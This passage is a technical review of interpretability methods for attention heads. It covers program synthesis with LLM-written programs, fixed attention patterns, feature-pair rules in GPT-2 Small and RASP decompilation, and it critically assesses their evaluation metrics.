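| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 79% | 88% |

BERT's heads were harder to fit, perhaps because they attend in both directions. The figures are somewhat uncertain because the main text ranks Llama highest, while an appendix describes its scores as generally moderate compared with GPT-2's close matches. Hayes, Li and Andreas also report that a substantial fraction of heads score below 40%.

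In their classification, programs that mainly attend to the first token fit a large share of GPT-2's heads. They point out that these heads can differ considerably, since a head may usually attend to the first token but occasionally do something else. That occasional behaviour most needs explaining, but it has the least influence on the score.

### Running the model with programs in place

Hayes, Li and Andreas tested whether the programs preserve what the heads contribute by replacing real attention patterns with the programs' output, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. They measured perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss) on TinyStories. With programs in 25% of the heads, the average increase in perplexity across the three models was "as low as" 16%, a rise in loss of about 0.15. They plot a curve for each model but don't give separate figures.

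They compared this with two other treatments of the same heads. Programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program in a head that normally attends to the first token, raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads replaced, so the model is evidently sensitive to where these heads attend. But we can learn little from this comparison about the details of the right programs, because many of the first heads replaced are sinks. Moving a sink head's attention to ordinary words probably makes it write large vectors at positions where it would normally write almost nothing.

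Deleting the heads by setting their output to zero (zero ablation) is a more demanding comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama, deletion did more damage than the programs at every stage. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes, Li and Andreas conclude that the first heads replaced are mostly sinks that contribute little to the model, and that the programs' advantage comes from later heads. Zero ablation also tends to exaggerate a head's importance, so doing less damage than it does is fairly weak evidence for the programs.

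They then tested the altered models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, common sense, and social and causal reasoning. Accuracy didn't fall significantly until programs had replaced 30% to 40% of the heads, so they conclude that the programs do almost everything that many heads do. But in GPT-2, deleting heads gave nearly the same accuracy as replacing them with programs until about half were gone, and in TinyLlama until about a third were. When deletion and replacement give similar accuracy, the benchmarks can't show that the programs do the heads' job. The evidence is better for Llama, where accuracy was higher with programs than with deletion.

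### Patterns that never read the text

A program is supposed to explain how attention depends on the text, so a natural comparison is a pattern that ignores the text altogether. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, tested such patterns as a way to make training cheaper. They took each head's average attention over a set of texts and approximated it as

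pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j))

where α has one number for each source position and ρ has one for each distance. The first can represent an attention sink and the second a preference for nearby tokens. Neither uses any information about which tokens the text contains.

They applied this to the heads whose attention varied least from text to text, in a 124-million-parameter model with 144 heads, the same number as GPT-2 Small. Replacing 25% of the heads after training raised perplexity by 8.2%. When they replaced the heads halfway through training, the model learned to work around the fixed patterns, and its perplexity ended up only 0.77% higher than an unaltered model's. The 8.2% figure is the fairer comparison for the programs, because Hayes, Li and Andreas put those into models that had finished training.

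The 8.2% increase from fixed patterns doesn't show that they are better than programs, which gave a 16% increase, because the models, texts and methods of choosing heads all differ. The fixed patterns also keep an average head's fractional weights, whereas a program that picks the right token may give it too much attention. Still, fixed patterns can replace a quarter of a model's heads without explaining how any of them responds to text, and the increase is moderate.

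The same caution applies to benchmarks. When Li and colleagues replaced the attention patterns in 10% of the heads of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with fixed patterns, without further training, average accuracy on five tasks fell by only 0.37 percentage points. Replacing more heads caused larger losses.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* tests patterns that use a little more information. For each pair of tokens in the vocabulary, it averages the attention that a head pays from one to the other across a corpus. Patterns built from these averages depend on which tokens are in a text but not on how they relate in that text. Early in the training of three Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, substituting these averages in every head left the loss on real text unchanged, at least for common tokens. The losses with and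 without the substitution began to differ around the time that induction appeared.

Unlike such a table, a program can search the text for an earlier copy of the current word and attend to whatever followed it. Showing that a program has captured this kind of behavior requires comparing it with the head's average pattern. Hayes, Li and Andreas don't report that comparison.

### Programs written for other heads

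The mean scores of 69% to 79% come from choosing each head's best program from the whole library for its model. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads (all but six of 144) and 99.9% of TinyLlama's (all but one of 704), the best program was one Claude had written for a different head.

The search raised the mean score by 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.39 in TinyLlama, so TinyLlama's original programs must have averaged only about 0.35. Claude was therefore not very good at working out a program for a head by looking at its attention. Writing hundreds of programs and checking all of them against every head worked better.

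A winning program can be correct for a head even if another head's examples inspired it, as long as it predicts the head's attention on new text. But a program can also win by being generic. A few recurring programs account for most of Llama's heads, and a program that fits fifty heads moderately well describes what they have in common but not what distinguishes them.

The wrong-category test can't detect this, since it only swaps programs between broad groups. Swapping programs between heads in the same category would be more informative. If swapping two heads' programs didn't make the model's predictions worse, then neither program would contain anything important that was specific to its head.

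Differences in library size also complicate the comparison between models. Hayes, Li and Andreas suggest that scores rise with scale because heads in larger models are more specialised. But TinyLlama's heads were each matched to the best of 704 programs and GPT-2's to the best of 144, and the best match from a larger library will tend to score higher. Library size can't explain why Llama scored higher than TinyLlama, since Llama's library was slightly smaller. Stronger attention sinks could explain that difference.

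### What a successful replacement leaves out

A program replaces only the attention pattern, and the head's OV circuit still processes the real residual stream vectors. If a program correctly sends attention from a verb to its subject, the model's predictions may not change, but the program doesn't specify whether the head then copies the subject, suppresses it or passes on whether it is plural. A complete substitute would also need a program for what the head writes.

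TinyStories limits the claim further. Hayes, Li and Andreas chose it because simple text makes a head's behaviour easier to isolate, but children's stories contain little computer code and few web addresses, acronyms or dates. If a head in Llama joined the pieces of years and long words, as the line width head does in Claude Haiku 3.5, it would rarely do so in these stories, and a program that always attended to the first token might reproduce its attention almost perfectly. The benchmarks use different text, but they measure the accuracy of answers, not whether a program still predicts its head's attention.

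Average perplexity can also hide failures at the few positions where a head matters. For head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, 5% of positions accounted for half of the head's benefit. McDougall and colleagues evaluated their explanation of that head with a measure called effect explained, which at least compares the damage from the replacement with the damage from ablating the same head. Calculating it for each program would distinguish heads that a program explains from heads that hardly affect the predictions.

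### Rules built from pairs of features

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues look for rules that cover both where a head attends and what that attention contributes to the head's output. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of each head in GPT-2 Small. To describe the heads' inputs, they used an existing dictionary of 24,576 residual-stream features.

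The method scores input features in two ways. The value score of feature k measures how much k promotes the chosen output feature when the head attends to it. It equals dₖᵀ W_Vᵀ u, where dₖ is the direction of feature k and u is the encoder direction of the output feature. The attention score of a pair (q, k) is the part of QK attribution that depends only on the weights, where q is a query feature at the current position and k is a key feature at an earlier one. If both scores are high, the head follows a skip-gram rule, which activates the output feature when k appears anywhere before q. For example, one feature in the first layer responds to "If" followed later by "then". Another, which needs a longer list of pairs, responds to "vehicle", "vehicles" or "truck" followed by words such as "cruise" and "seat".

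In an absence rule, a distractor prevents the expected response. One feature activates on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, but not if "twitter" comes in between. The value scores are 0.119 for "://" and only −0.007 for "twitter", so what the head reads from "twitter" can't do much to cancel the feature. The suppression comes from softmax. Suppose the total attention scores at "com" are 2 for "://", 4 for "twitter" and 0 for a resting position with no value. The contributions to the feature are then as follows:

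| Text | Weight on "://" | Weight on "twitter" | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without "twitter" | 0.88 | none | 0.105 |
| With "twitter" | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.008 |

"twitter" would reduce the total to 0.014 even if its value score were exactly zero, just by taking attention away from "://". Someone who read only the texts that activate this feature would conclude that it detects web addresses, because the Twitter addresses would be missing from the sample.

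Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. In head 0.10, which also attends to repeated names in IOI prompts, one feature tends to be stronger when "games" has appeared several times. A head can count by dividing attention between copies of the word and a sink. If every copy of "games" has the same attention score as the sink, one copy receives 1/2 of the attention, two together receive 2/3, and three together receive 3/4. Friedman and colleagues found only a few examples of counting rules.

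### How the rules are found and tested

The input dictionary allows about 600 million pairs of query and key features, so Friedman and colleagues search selectively. For each output feature, they take the 100 key features with the highest value scores, and for each of these, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They then rank the resulting 10,000 pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by using a small set of texts to measure how much the output feature's activation would change if the pair's attention score changed slightly. The second ranking finds more of the activations with fewer pairs, but produces somewhat more false alarms.

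For the test, they sampled 100 features from each head and predicted that a feature would be active whenever the text matched at least one of its pairs. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, so the description is explicit but long.

The test is also lenient. Its positive examples are the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and its negative examples are an equal number of random texts where the feature is inactive. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that random texts seldom resemble the positive ones, so a rule that is too broad can still score well. Suppose a rule catches 90% of activations and gives a false alarm on 5% of inactive texts. In a balanced sample, 95% of its positive predictions are correct. If the feature is active at only one position in 1,000, as few as 2% would be correct on ordinary text.

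Absence rules are another reason to expect false alarms. Most skip-gram features had a potential distractor, and the share grew in later layers. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor, and the feature was weaker in those texts on average. Friedman and colleagues tested this in the first layer by adding one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of texts that activated the feature, and the activation fell further with each copy.

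Features in later layers are harder to describe this way. They need more pairs, and the predictions are still worse. In the first layer, an input feature corresponds to a token, so a rule can name actual words. In later layers, the inputs are the results of earlier rules and MLP layers, so describing them in words requires either ever longer rules or going back to reading examples.

The search also assumes that the same source feature attracts attention and carries the content. That assumption fails for a head that always attends to the previous token and outputs whether it is an adjective, because the attention depends on the token's position while the value depends on its meaning. Other features may depend on several pairs at once, and a list of separate pairs would be too simple for them. For example, "if" and "then" might match only when they are close together.

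One proposal for improving the rules is to learn features directly from the head's queries and keys. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this on a head that carries information about a plural subject to the last token of a prompt. The study removed 1,024 learned features from the query one at a time. In 11.04% of cases, this weakened the link between a "plural noun" feature and a "say a plural verb" feature by more than half, compared with 11.62% for random directions. The learned features were therefore no better than random directions at explaining this link, though the test covered only one connection in one head.

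### Stricter programs and stronger writers

In some later work, a program must do more than reproduce an attention pattern. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates a whole transformer into RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. It then uses interventions to find a small part of the program that is enough to do the task. Because the translation covers the whole network, it includes the heads' outputs as well as their attention patterns. The method often recovered simple programs from models that still worked on inputs longer than those in training. So far, the evidence comes from small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks, where a short program was known or likely to exist.

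*How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (2026) moves closer to ordinary language models by extracting logical rules from DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, and six layers of BERT. One version of the method learns rules that predict which source tokens a head selects. It counts a token as selected if its attention score is within 1.5 of the highest in the row, so it gets at least 22% as much attention as the leading token. Unlike IoU, this doesn't penalise a rule for small errors in the weights. The experiments use texts of at most 64 tokens.

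Stronger language models may also write better programs than Claude Sonnet 4 did. In the study that Kundu replicated, GPT-6 Astra used only the weights and listed exactly the heads that measurements had identified as copying heads. But Claude Opus 5.5 answered "English" whatever the training text was. A program writer that falls back on familiar answers might keep proposing well-known types of head. Some of the programs for BERT in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* include a diagonal line of attention that the real head doesn't have, which may be an early sign of this.

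Kundu checked for such guesses by including ten untrained networks, and Claude recognised all of them as untrained. Program synthesis could use the same control. A head with small random weights attends almost evenly to every available position, so one line of Python would match its attention pattern with an IoU close to 1, although the head has learned nothing.
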